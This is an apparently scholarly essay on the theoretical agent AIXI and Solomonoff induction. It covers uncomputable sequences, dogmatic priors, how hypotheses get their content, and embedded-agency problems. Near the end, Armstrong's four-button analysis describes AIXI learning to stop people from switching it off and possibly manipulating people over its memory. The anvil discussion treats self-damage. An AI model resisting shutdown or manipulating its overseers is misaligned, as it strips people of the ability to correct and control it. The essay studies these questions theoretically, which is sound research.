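For example, if the first two binary digits are 11, the constant is at least 0.75. We can run all programs side by side and add each program's probability to a total when it halts. Once the total reaches 0.75, no other two-bit program can halt, because its probability of 0.25 would bring the total to at least 1, and the constant is less than 1. With more digits, the same procedure can determine whether longer programs halt, although it may take unimaginably long.

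In the dialogue, Bob believes that an orb is emitting the digits of Chaitin's constant. He has calculated the first two decimal digits, and they match. Alice, who predicts with Solomonoff's mixture, finds this only mildly surprising, since two digits would match by chance one time in a hundred. Bob boasts that he can now predict the orb, but then admits that he cannot compute the later digits either, and they look random to both of them.

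Bob then uses the orb's digits to work out which theorems mathematicians will prove, and his predictions come true. Alice can do this too, because a program can follow Bob's method, so it is among her hypotheses. As the two-orb example shows, a hypothesis can treat the digits themselves as random and still use them to predict something else, and every successful prediction increases the hypothesis's weight. This answers one reader's objection that Alice would treat the orb's successes as coincidences.

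Alice has no hypothesis on which the orb emits exactly the digits of Chaitin's constant, so on the expression reading she does not understand what the orb is. On the prediction reading she does, because after a limited total loss her forecasts are as good as Bob's. On the learning reading the answer is mixed, because her weights come to favour programs that use the digits as Bob does, but no amount of evidence can make them favour a program that has all the digits in advance.

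The tie between Alice and Bob depends on Bob's thinking being computable. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a mailing-list discussion with Yudkowsky and others, Dai (2009) asked what would happen if people could enhance their minds with uncomputable physics. The dominance bound would not apply to such a person, who might predict better than the mixture. Alice might then fall behind without limit, unless she could see that person's forecasts before making her own and learn to copy them, as she would with an orb.

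### Would a larger hypothesis class help?

One could try to repair the universal prior by using definitions in a formal language, instead of programs, as hypotheses. The hypothesis "This box is a halting oracle" would then have a short definition and a positive weight.

Dai (2012) argued in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that the problem would return. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. Suppose an alien claims to have a device that can tell whether any sentence of the new language is true. The language cannot define such a device, so the new prior gives the claim a probability of zero. Most people would think the claim unlikely but not impossible.

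Dai's other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number not definable in under a certain number of words". For any probability distribution over the whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which it gives less than some extremely tiny probability. This description of the number is short, so if short descriptions deserve high probabilities, the number should have one, but by construction its probability is tiny. Dai concluded that no formal distribution fully captures the idea that simple things are more probable.

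Demski, another participant in the 2009 discussion, suspected that the number's definition might be faulty, as other paradoxical definitions are. Dai replied that the definition is perfectly clear for any particular well-defined distribution. If Dai is right, each richer language makes some new concepts expressible and leaves others out. If understanding also requires expression, then every such agent fails to understand something.

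Yudkowsky answered that Solomonoff's prior is meant to match any computable method of forecasting, including the methods of people who believe in uncomputable things, not to list all the ways the world could be. In 2012, Dai still considered it an open question whether this was "good enough" for practical purposes, since the agent would not have beliefs we would regard as correct.

### Good forecasts and bad bets

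Dai had already tried to show that a person could beat Solomonoff's mixture. His examples use the busy beaver numbers. BB($n$) is the largest number of steps a Turing machine with $n$ states can take before halting, if it starts with a blank tape. BB(1) is 1, BB(2) is 6, and BB(4) is 107, but the numbers grow faster than any computable function.

In a comment on *Complexity and Intelligence*, Dai described a sequence with BB(1) ones followed by a zero, then BB(2) ones followed by a zero, and so on. After each symbol, the predictor must give the probability that another zero will ever appear. Dai argued that the mixture's probability would get arbitrarily close to 0 during the immense runs of ones. A mathematician who suspected the pattern would correctly keep the probability above some fixed level.

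This example does not contradict the dominance bound, which applies to forecasts of each successive symbol. The mathematician knows that a zero will come but cannot compute when, and so gains at most a limited advantage in predicting the symbols. However, no finite run of ones can disprove the forecast that a zero will come eventually. The example fails if we count only forecasts of the next symbol, but if Dai's calculation is right, it shows that the mixture can remain badly wrong about the distant future.

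In 2009 Dai proposed a contest in which predictors must guess the next symbol outright. A being with a hypercomputer, a machine that can compute uncomputable functions, computes each of the mixture's guesses and supplies the opposite symbol, so the mixture is always wrong. A trivial program that always guesses 0 is right whenever the mixture guesses 1, which happens infinitely often.

Yudkowsky replied that one should score the probabilities instead of counting correct guesses. Suppose the mixture gives the wrong symbol a probability of 50.1%. Its guess is wrong, but it loses only 1.003 bits, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that treats the sequence as a fair coin. In this contest the mixture always gives the right symbol a probability of at most one half, so its extra loss relative to the fair-coin predictor never shrinks. Because the total extra loss is limited, the mixture's probabilities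 must approach 50%. They therefore have almost no error, even though the mixture guesses wrong infinitely many times.

This is little comfort to someone who has to act on the guesses. Yudkowsky considered the contest unnatural, because the environment is a hostile intelligence more powerful than the agent, and asked for a more natural case. Dai then proposed a betting game on a sequence like the first one, with runs of ones of length BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. In each round, the player bets either on 0, which pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise, or on 1, which pays $2^{-100}$ whatever the next symbol is.

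A person who knows how the sequence works will bet on 1 in every round after the first few. They cannot compute when the next zero will come, but they can prove that waiting for it costs more than it is worth, because the runs are so long that the tiny payments add up to a huge sum. An agent that uses the mixture bets on 0 whenever the mixture gives 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$. This happens in rounds whose position has a short description given the history, such as the round at twice the length of the last run. In the later runs, all these bets fail, because the position of the next zero has no description that short.

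The agent loses only $2^{-100}$ on each failed bet, and less than about 1 on all the failed bets in one run, since there are fewer than $2^{100}$ programs shorter than 100 bits. But every later run also contains failed bets, so over an endless game the agent falls behind the person without limit. The busy beaver numbers make the runs impossibly long, so Dai also described a version in which each run is at most about $2^{101}$ ones longer than the last.

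The dominance bound still holds here. Every computable predictor does badly when the zeros arrive, and the mixture's total loss stays within a constant of each predictor's total loss. But always betting on 1 does not require a good forecast of the zeros. AIXI can therefore do as well as any computable rival on the prediction reading and still fail on the action reading.

One objection is that the comparison is unfair because the person knows from the start that the sequence is built from busy beaver numbers, and AIXI does not. In other environments that begin the same way, betting on 0 might be better. Dai agreed that explaining how anyone could suspect such a pattern without being told is a deep problem. But he was disputing the claim that AIXI does at least as well as any computable agent even in an uncomputable world, and one exception is enough to refute that.

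### Why AIXI learns the value only of what it does

AIXI can fail on the action reading in ordinary computable worlds too. An agent that only watches the orbs receives the same data whatever it expects, but AIXI's actions affect which percepts it receives. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every percept AIXI actually receives, Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights, however much they disagree about what would have followed other actions.

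Suppose the second orb has a lid. The agent earns a reward of 0.02 per cycle as long as it leaves the lid closed. It has two hypotheses about what happens if it lifts the lid. Under one, which has 1% of the weight, the second orb copies the first orb, and the agent earns 1 per cycle from then on. Under the other, which has 99% of the weight, the agent earns 0 forever. Lifting the lid has an expected reward of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 per cycle, so the agent leaves it closed.

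Both hypotheses correctly predict a reward of 0.02 for this, so the weights stay at 1% and 99%, and the agent never lifts the lid, even if doing so would multiply its reward by fifty. It predicts the value of its own policy exactly, but it never tests its forecast about the alternative.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the same thing can happen to AIXI. For any computable policy, such as never lifting the lid, there is an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this permanent zero reward "hell". The environment is computable enough to belong to AIXI's hypothesis class, so they could build a new mixture that gives it a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where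 $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

As long as the agent follows the policy, the two parts of the new mixture predict the same percepts, so the hell environment keeps its share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a departure from the policy is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

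The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects an average reward above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hell environment has about 99% of the weight, and an expected average of 0.02 is enough for the agent to keep the lid closed. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the prospect of hell can make AIXI follow any computable policy.

The new prior is still universal, because it gives every hypothesis in the class some weight. AIXI can therefore express the hypothesis that the second orb copies the first, and it predicts the percepts it actually receives. But it never learns about the copying, because it never takes the one action that would provide the evidence.

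Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, which makes AIXI's actions irrelevant when the agent has a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. They choose a universal machine on which every program begins with $m$ extra bits, and each bit determines whether to swap the agent's two possible actions in one cycle. All combinations of swaps have equal weight, so for every program that rewards lifting the lid, another of the same length gives the same reward for leaving it closed. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on the rule for breaking ties. They concede that this machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program has more than $m$ bits.

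For pure prediction, the choice of universal machine matters much less, because switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by at most a constant. The choice may matter more for predictors that anyone could build. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) points out that different versions of Solomonoff's prior converge as data accumulate, but that their computable approximations do not always converge.

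Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI's actions. If the lifetime is fixed, every policy is the one that AIXI follows on some universal machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as possible on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence if the measure uses a different machine. With another choice of machine for the measure, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. So if "AIXI understands copying" is a claim about AIXI's actions, it is incomplete until the speaker specifies the universal machine.

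A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI act well for the wrong reasons. "Always bet on 1" is a computable policy, so under some universal machine, AIXI follows it in Dai's betting game for as long as it expects the policy to yield more than $\varepsilon$. It would avoid all the failed bets, but only because it expected any other bet to end all future reward, and it would do the same if the sequence had nothing to do with busy beaver numbers.

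Leike and Hutter mention that adding an exploration component can reduce the damage from a bad prior. Such an agent would sometimes lift the lid even when its weights gave that action a lower expected reward, and could then find out that the second orb copies the first. But it would no longer be AIXI, which by definition always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

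## Do AIXI's hypotheses mean anything without an interpreter?

Calling one of AIXI's programs "the hypothesis that the second orb copies the first" assumes that the program is about orbs. The critic in the 2011 thread under *Where do selfish values come from?* questioned that assumption, referring to AIXI's "alien ontology" and to programs that "could be interpreted in many possible ways".

A programmer might name one of a program's variables "tree" or "copy of me", but the universal machine reads just a string of bits, which contains no such names. AIXI's equation uses only each program's length and what it prints in response to AIXI's actions.

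Even a very simple hypothesis fits several stories. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, the first orb shows a random bit every second and the second orb shows the same bit. The second orb may copy the first, the first may copy the second, both may repeat a signal from a hidden transmitter, or there may be only one orb and a mirror. An agent that only watches would see the same thing in each case. If the agent had a button that forced the first orb to show 1, it could distinguish between some of these stories. Pressing the button would make the second orb show 1 if the second copies the first, but not if the first normally copies the second. Each new action can rule out some stories, but one can always add a hidden part that never affects the percepts.

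### One set of forecasts, many mixtures

The ambiguity goes further, because the same forecasts can come from different sets of hypotheses. The agent that watched the two orbs started with a weight of 1/4 on copying and 3/4 on independence. After $n$ matches, its probability of another match is

$$\frac{2^n + 1.5}{2^n + 3}.$$

This probability starts at 5/8 and approaches 1. A much simpler device could count the matches, apply the formula until the first mismatch, and give a match probability 1/2 from then on. Its forecasts would equal the agent's for every possible sequence, but it would have one rule and no hypothesis about copying.

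We can also keep the copying hypothesis but change its weight. Suppose we add a single hypothesis, the "blend", whose probabilities are the average of those from copying and independence. If copying gets a weight of 1%, the blend 48% and independence 51%, then copying contributes 1% directly and 24% through the blend. The total is the original 25%, so the forecasts don't change. But after many matches, the blend assigns the data only about half the probability that copying does. Since the blend started with 48 times copying's weight, it ends up with about 24 times.

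| Way of writing the agent | Starting weights | Share of the copying hypothesis after many matches |
|---|---|---|
| Two hypotheses | Copying 25%, independence 75% | Approaches 100% |
| Three hypotheses | Copying 1%, blend 48%, independence 51% | Approaches 4% |
| One rule | The formula 100% | There is no such hypothesis |

The universal prior has the same flexibility. Solomonoff defined it by feeding random bits to a universal machine, and Leonid Levin later defined it as a weighted sum of the hypotheses in the class. The two kinds of prior were already known to differ by at most constant factors. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves that the two definitions give exactly the same set of priors. In one direction, every program for the universal machine begins with a code for some other machine, so one can group the random inputs by their opening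 code, and a machine with a 3-bit code gets a weight of 1/8. In the other direction, one starts with the weights and builds a universal machine with codes of the right lengths. A hypothesis with a weight of 3/8, for example, gets one 2-bit code and one 3-bit code, because 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg showed in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* that the coin supplying the random bits doesn't even have to be fair. Suppose it lands heads 90% of the time. A program of five heads then has a probability of about 59%, and a program of two tails only 1%, so shorter programs are no longer always more probable. But for every universal machine fed by this coin, another universal machine fed by a fair coin produces the same prior. The result holds for any computable source of bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

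Sterkenburg also used a version of the blending trick to move weight around within a fixed list of hypotheses. Hutter had argued that weights based on the shortest description of each hypothesis are the best choice, because no other permitted weights exceed them by more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg calls this optimality "meaningless" because every universal mixture can be written with weights that have that property. In a later chapter, *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg adds that the mixture predicts well because of dominance, which is the same however one writes the mixture. It is then unclear what the preference for simplicity contributes.

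These theorems concern pure prediction, but blending also works for AIXI, because a weighted sum of environments in its class is itself in the class. Of the four readings of "AIXI understands this", blending creates a problem only for the learning reading, which depends on the individual weights. The table shows that this reading can be true of one way of writing an agent and false of another. The expression reading is unaffected because every way of writing the mixture includes the whole class, and the prediction and action readings are unaffected because they depend only on the total. Hutter's equation does specify a particular list of programs and weights, but a claim about those weights is a claim about the written definition, and someone who knew only the policy could not check it.

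### When the forecasts run out

The choice of reading has not affected what the agent does so far, but it can when a hypothesis stops making predictions. Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. They add to the probability of the history so far, but not to that of any continuation. If a history has a probability of 0.010 and its only two continuations have probabilities of 0.006 and 0.003, then 0.001 is missing, or 10% of the history's probability.

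With a universal prior, the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to less than one after every history. Wood and colleagues prove this by taking any program that prints the history and constructing a slightly longer one that runs the first program until it has printed the history, then stops.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. A policy gives an action only for histories that end in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They prove that an agent values death exactly as it would value entering a state where the reward is always 0.

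Adding a constant to every reward, which normally changes nothing, can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour. An agent that knows its environment might have an action that is certain to end the interaction. It avoids that action if all other futures bring positive rewards. But if someone subtracts enough to make every reward negative, it takes the action at once, because the 0 it gets from ending the interaction is now the best result available.

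An agent that has to learn about its environment becomes surer of surviving the longer it survives. Suppose AIXI compares a computable environment that has a 10% chance of ending in each cycle with an otherwise identical one that never ends. Each percept multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. If the odds start even, after 50 cycles they are about 194 to 1 in favour of the safe environment, even if the risky one is real. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent would not observe it. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero. It may still assign a high probability to dying if it jumped off a cliff, provided it never jumps.

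Whether this growing confidence is a mistake depends on how we interpret the hypotheses. If the missing probability is a chance of death, AIXI is badly wrong about a real danger. If the hypotheses are only forecasters, AIXI is sensibly shifting its weight from those that might stop producing predictions to those that will not.

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The missing 10% then belongs to some unknown continuation, so the agent considers every way of distributing it and values a policy by the worst case. A third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore the hypotheses that have stopped and scale up the rest until the probabilities add up to one.

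Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that shows how much this matters. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before giving it. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and a reward in cycle $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$.

| Policy | Missing part means death | Missing part means ignorance | Missing part scaled away |
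|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |

Always playing safe leaves no probability missing and is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Under the death reading, the risky policy's reward in cycle $t$ arrives with probability $2^{-t}$, so the policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow a break is a reward of 1 in the cycle of the break and every cycle after it. By Wyeth and Hutter's formula, this adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3. If one rescales the probabilities to remove the gap, the risky action gives a reward of 2 in every cycle, and the policy is worth 2. An agent that reads the gap as death should therefore play safe, while agents that treat it in either of the other two ways should take the risk, although all three start from the same probabilities.

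The first two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, since the worst continuation and death then both give zero reward. They differ sharply when rewards can be negative. An agent that assumes the worst continuation has no reason to end the interaction, because that continuation gives the lowest reward forever. Adding a constant to all rewards also leaves its choices unchanged, since every continuation gains the same amount.

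Hutter's one-line equation contains yet another rule: a program that stops early contributes nothing, not even the rewards it paid before it stopped.

All of these readings face objections. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the actual chance of death, and they admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Sterkenburg thinks the missing probability is mainly a technical necessity. No computable predictor can do as well as every computable predictor, and allowing programs that may stop is one way to get a class that contains mixtures of all its own members. Sterkenburg also asks why, if the end of the world is worth predicting, we would not encode it in the data like everything else. A forecaster could then give "the end" its own probability, and nobody would have to infer it from the missing probability.

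### What could fix a hypothesis's content?

The probabilities in the risky environment do not determine whether their shortfall is about death. If it is about anything, something else must make it so, and views differ on what that could be.

On one view, a hypothesis gets its meaning from its use in prediction and action. Martin and colleagues come close to this view when they point out that an agent can deal with death effectively without explicitly representing it. Their agent acts as if death had a reward of 0, though that value is not written down anywhere. If acting appropriately is enough, the agent has a grasp of death.

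This works well for a mixture as a whole, but less well for its parts. The three ways of writing the orb agent have the same use, so we cannot tell from use whether most of the agent's weight is on copying. A defender could define each hypothesis's content by what it would predict if it had all the weight, but then "the second orb copies the first" and "the second orb is a mirror image" would have the same content for an agent that only watches. Yet two people who held those beliefs would disagree about the world, even if neither could ever find out who was right.

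Someone might tell them apart by looking inside the program. On this second view, a program is about two orbs if it has two parts related as the orbs are, with one part taking its value from the other. A program that prints the same pairs from a stored list has no such parts, so it is not about copying. The person who made the 2011 claim seems to have had this kind of match in mind, because no program's workings can match those of an uncomputable copy of AIXI.

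But a program's structure usually matches too many things to determine what the program is about. A weight bouncing on a spring and the charge in a simple electrical circuit obey the same equation. A program that calculates one also calculates the other, step by step, so its structure gives no reason to say that it is about springs rather than circuits. Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation exclude Searle's wall, but they don't exclude the spring or the circuit, since both have the right pattern of cause and effect. What the program is about would have to depend on something outside it, such as a wire from the circuit to the agent's sensors. AIXI's formal definition includes percepts but not what causes them.

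A third possibility is that a program means whatever an interpreter takes it to mean, as a blue line on a map means a river because of how people use maps. This explains why the critic could find so many interpretations. Similarly, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how an advanced AI might divide up the world, notes that we ascribe concepts to creatures without language on pragmatic grounds, which leaves it unclear whether a dog has any representation of a human being.

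But the interpreter's own thoughts must mean something too. If they need a further interpreter, the explanation never ends. If they do not, then thoughts can have content without an interpreter, and the view must explain why a program in a machine cannot have it in the same way. The most natural explanation would be that the interpreter's thoughts have the right use, structure or causes, which is how the other views explain content.

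The remaining view is that AIXI has expectations about percepts but no concepts. On this view, the universal prior is a function that assigns each history a number, and the hypotheses are a convenient way to define it. Nobody then has to decide what a program is about, and it is no longer puzzling that the mixture can be written in different ways.

This may be the best description of AIXI's policy, but the argument for it would also imply that people have no concepts, since a brain too receives only nerve signals and learns to anticipate more of them. Replying that people's brains have the right internal structure, or that people use words for things in a shared world, relies on one of the other views. The view also suits AIXI better than some other agents, because AIXI's rewards arrive as percepts. By contrast, according to the essay on alien concepts, an agent whose goal is to maximise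 the number of paperclips needs a model of the world that includes paperclips.

### Looking for "tree" among alien hypotheses

If a program's structure determines what it represents, a search for the concept of a tree in AIXI succeeds trivially, because AIXI's hypothesis class contains every program, including simulations of every kind of forest. The weight of those programs would be more informative, but as with the orbs, it can depend on how one writes the mixture.

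The programs with the most weight might not have any part that corresponds to a tree. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* observes that tracking a cannonball takes far more computing with quantum mechanics than with classical mechanics, and differences like this give ordinary agents a reason to keep familiar concepts. AIXI lacks this reason because it weights programs by their length, not their running time. A short program that simulates every atom in a forest would outweigh a longer one with a variable for each tree, even if the short one took a billion years to print the next percept.

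If a hypothesis gets its content from how it is used, it matters less that the program simulates atoms. Suppose AIXI's percepts include people's speech. To predict when someone will say "tree", AIXI has to respond differently to trees and lampposts, and the atom program can do this because it also simulates the speaker. According to the essay, concepts of visible things will probably remain fairly human for a similar reason, while those of physics and mathematics will probably become much stranger. There may be no better way to predict what people count as a dog than by the features they use themselves. The essay also mentions the natural abstractions hypothesis, associated with John Wentworth, that basic features of the world lead almost all minds to similar concepts. If that is right, most agents with limited computing power would form the concept of a tree, but it is less clear that AIXI,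 which has no such limit, would.

An interpreter could write a translation that specifies which groups of simulated atoms count as trees. Two translations might classify every oak the same way but differ on a sapling or a fallen trunk, and both would fit the program equally well. The choice between them would depend on what the interpreter wanted to know.

If AIXI has only expectations about percepts, there is no concept to find, but people could still calculate AIXI's probability of seeing a tree. They would sort all possible camera images into those that show a tree and those that do not, then add up AIXI's probabilities for the first group. This total gives no forecast about a tree that will never appear on camera, or about a copy of AIXI in another room that never affects its percepts.

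## Can AIXI understand that it is part of the world?

The most debated question here is whether AIXI could understand that it is part of the world it acts in. Critics who deny this usually give two reasons. The first is that AIXI's hypotheses are programs and no program computes AIXI, so none of them can contain it. The second is that Hutter's equation separates the agent from its environment, a division called the Cartesian boundary. Many discussions treat these as one problem, but they have different consequences, and researchers have since designed agents that remove one and keep the other.

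### The argument from uncomputability

AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, but AIXI itself is not computable. Therefore, the argument goes, none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. A similar argument applies to AIXItl, because it needs far more steps per cycle than any program it searches through is allowed to use.

The premises are true, but the conclusion also requires assuming that a hypothesis about a machine must be able to produce everything the machine would ever do. At any moment AIXI has taken only finitely many actions, so some program lists them. If AIXI chooses between two actions at each step, listing a thousand of its actions takes about a thousand bits. Such a list would be a poor hypothesis because it does not predict the next action.

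AIXI seldom needs such a list, because the programs in Hutter's equation read AIXI's actions from a tape. Suppose AIXI runs on a robot with a lamp that lights whenever the robot turns left, and the robot can see the lamp in a mirror. A very short program, "show a lit lamp after each left turn", predicts the lamp perfectly without having to model what made the robot turn left.

The difficulty arises when percepts depend on another AIXI whose actions are not on the tape, such as an opponent at cards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the universal mixture belongs to its own hypothesis class, because a program can approximate it from below, but that AIXI's policy is not in that class, because choosing an action means comparing two values. If the lower bounds so far are 0.50 for left and 0.49 for right, the bound for right may still overtake the bound for left. AIXI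 therefore has a hypothesis that matches another AIXI's forecasts, but none that matches the other agent's choices in every situation.

The theorem that AIXI's forecasts converge to the truth no longer applies in a world with a second AIXI. The forecasts could still be good, for example if the other player happens to fold every hand, which a short program can predict. So the argument proves only that, on the expression reading, AIXI does not understand its equals. It does not show that AIXI could never learn where its body is, how it moves or what would break it.

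### The boundary in the equation

Hutter's equation sums over percepts but only maximizes over actions, so it does not allow for different ways the next action might come about. Every plan assumes that AIXI will take the best action in each later cycle, whatever happens to the computer running it in the meantime. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating them.

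This does not result from uncomputability, since the simple agent with three programs and a lifetime of two cycles plans the same way.

One AIXI researcher, replying anonymously to the critics, argued that damage to a robot is usually another environment. For example, if the output that used to move the left arm moves the right arm from cycle 718 onwards, a program can describe this change, so AIXI can learn about it. The reply is correct for damage between the computer and the arm, but not for damage to the calculation itself.

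For example, suppose a robot that runs AIXI gets a reward of 1 per cycle for pulling the correct one of two levers. It can also run a fan, which reduces its reward by 0.1 per cycle, and without the fan it overheats. If the heat crosses the wires to the arm, so that choosing left pulls the right-hand lever, AIXI can learn to choose the opposite lever and still earn 1, so it is right to leave the fan off. But if the heat disturbs the calculation, so that the computer picks the wrong lever, the robot earns 0. AIXI's equation still gives a cycle without the fan a value of 1 and a cycle with it a value of 0.9, because the equation is defined as if the robot always picks the best lever, so the robot turns off the fan.

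Experience does not correct this, because in the record the robot pulled the wrong lever and earned 0, which is what AIXI's programs predict for the wrong lever. Strictly speaking, the overheated computer has stopped running AIXI, which by definition always takes the best action. AIXI's plans leave out the possibility that its computer will run something else.

### Four buttons

Stuart Armstrong, who probably made the original claim in 2011, later worked out which parts of itself AIXI would protect. He imagined an AIXI whose goal is to have as many "grues" as possible, where grues are arbitrary objects that it creates by outputting 1 and destroys by outputting 0. People nearby can press a button, and Armstrong considered four things the button might do.

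| Effect of the button | What AIXI's record shows afterwards | Would AIXI try to stop people pressing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches AIXI off for one cycle | The clock has jumped ahead, and some grues may be missing | Yes |
| Reverses AIXI's decision rule | AIXI output 0 and a grue disappeared, as usual | No |
| Erases AIXI's memory | Nothing | No, or only indirectly |
| Alters AIXI's memory | The record conflicts with other evidence | Yes, if the change looks harmful |

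AIXI learns to guard its power supply without any hypothesis about being switched off. From AIXI's perspective, pressing the off button makes the universe skip a cycle, and grues may decay or go missing during the gap. It could also learn to avoid power surges and heavy knocks for the same reason.

The reversed decision rule works like the fan example. A commenter objected that AIXI would surely notice that the number of grues falls whenever someone presses the button. Armstrong answered that AIXI already has a complete explanation for the fall, which is that it output 0. The button adds nothing to that explanation, so AIXI has no reason to guard the button.

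Altered memories are the most doubtful case. Armstrong thought that AIXI would treat its memories as accurate and conclude that the world had changed in some strange way. It would then look for the cause, and might manipulate people into making the changes it liked. A commenter replied that after the change, AIXI would simply consider worlds in which the altered history was true all along. Armstrong answered that crude alterations leave traces. If AIXI remembers counting 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6 grues but knows of no way to make two at once, it can infer that something odd happened around the fourth count. An alteration without such traces would go unnoticed, as it would with a person.

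Another objection was that AIXI maximises a reward signal rather than the number of grues, so it might take control of the signal instead. AIXI would then protect something different, but it would still leave its decision rule unguarded for the same reason. None of the four answers depends on uncomputability, so the claim that AIXI "can't find itself in the universe" does not predict them, although the boundary does predict the most worrying one.

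### The anvil

In the best-known example, critics said that a robot running AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer just to see what would happen. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, defended this worry in a written dialogue with an imaginary supporter of AIXI.

The supporter suggests giving AIXI a scanner that reads its own transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still have no hypothesis in which damage to the transistors changes its later choices. The supporter then suggests training AIXI with small punishments, for instance whenever it approaches a cliff. But AIXI might suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom. It might also notice that the punishments come from a trainer pressing a button, and expect them to stop once the trainer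 leaves.

Bensinger also considers adding a special "death" symbol to the percepts. A program that prints AIXI's history and then "death" forever will be longer than some program that prints the same history and carries on as before. So if AIXI has never seen the symbol, it will assign a low probability to seeing it next. He argues that programs that halt would have the same problem. AIXI assigns some probability to receiving no more percepts, which Martin and colleagues interpret as its chance of dying, but nothing ensures that this probability is high when an anvil is about to fall.

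Specialists in AIXI were less worried. One wrote that an AIXI with a body would observe parts of it and form a model good enough for reasoning about changes to itself. The model would never be perfect, but people do not fully understand themselves either. Another pointed out that no learner, human or otherwise, experiences its own death in advance, and that a permanently black image with the lowest reward would be an adequate description of it. According to Cole Wyeth, Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. We learn about our bodies by watching them, as when we see our own hand hold a pen, and people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly managed fine.

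But people also feel pain, and those who cannot often injure themselves badly, sometimes fatally, despite having normal intelligence and ordinary ideas about death. This suggests that watching one's body is not enough to learn to protect it, and that engineers should give AIXI a low reward for minor damage long before it encounters an anvil.

For an anvil that destroys the whole computer, the specialists have the better argument. AIXI's hypotheses include programs in which its actions have no effect after the crash and the reward stays at 0 forever. Such a program is wrong about the actions, since AIXI would no longer take any, but it predicts the right total reward. AIXI could give it more weight after watching other robots break, much as we learn about death from other people, but there is no guarantee that this would be enough. Bensinger mentions the rival hypothesis that AIXI will be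 able to lift heavier things by telepathy once its body no longer gets in the way.

The boundary matters more when damage leaves the computer running. Describing an overheated processor that picks the wrong lever doesn't require a program with a reward of 0, and AIXI will keep expecting to pick the right lever. The fan illustrates what AIXI's equation leaves out better than the anvil does.

### Could AIXI conclude that its actions do nothing?

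AIXI might also go wrong by learning too much physics. *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes a hypothetical computer that runs an approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box, with one wire for inputs and another for outputs. Two models fit the approximation's experience.

In one model, the agent's actions determine the signal on the output wire, and physics determines everything else. In the other, physics determines everything, including the computer and therefore the signal on the wire, and the model ignores the actions on the tape. The purely physical model does not need a description of which wire the agent controls. By the post's estimate, this makes it about 10,000 bits shorter, which would give it $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight.

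A model that ignores the agent's actions predicts the same reward for all of them, so the choice depends on the other models. The post argues that these would include strange models that are still shorter than the sensible one, such as one that predicts a large reward for outputting a particular string of bits. The agent would try one such string after another. A commenter replied that for every program that rewards a string, another of about the same length punishes it, so the two should cancel out. The post had already called complete cancellation very unlikely.

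A later comment makes a stronger objection. The sensible model reads AIXI's actions from the tape, but the physical model has to produce them, and no program can do that in general for AIXI itself. If each action is as hard to predict as a coin toss and the agent sees its effect, the physical model loses one bit of support per cycle, so its lead of 10,000 bits is gone after 10,000 cycles. The uncomputability that was supposed to stop AIXI from finding itself would here protect it from a false conclusion. A computable approximation has less protection, since a simulation of its computer could predict its actions exactly.

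### Two games that AIXItl cannot win

In 2014 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described two games to show that a physical AIXItl would not be an ideal agent. One, the Precommitment game, takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect each other's programs. The robot Rob carries cargo worth $1, and the robot Omega carries cargo worth $100. Rob gets credit for whatever is in its home square after five steps.

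Omega is willing to trade but is too simple to simulate Rob, so it looks at the first eight slots of Rob's memory. If they contain a short program that will clearly drop Rob's cargo and then wait, Omega drops its own cargo. Rob can then pick up the $100 and carry it home. A small program written for the purpose wins every time, but AIXItl never does, however often it plays. Its actions control only the output slot, so it cannot clear its own program out of the other slots.

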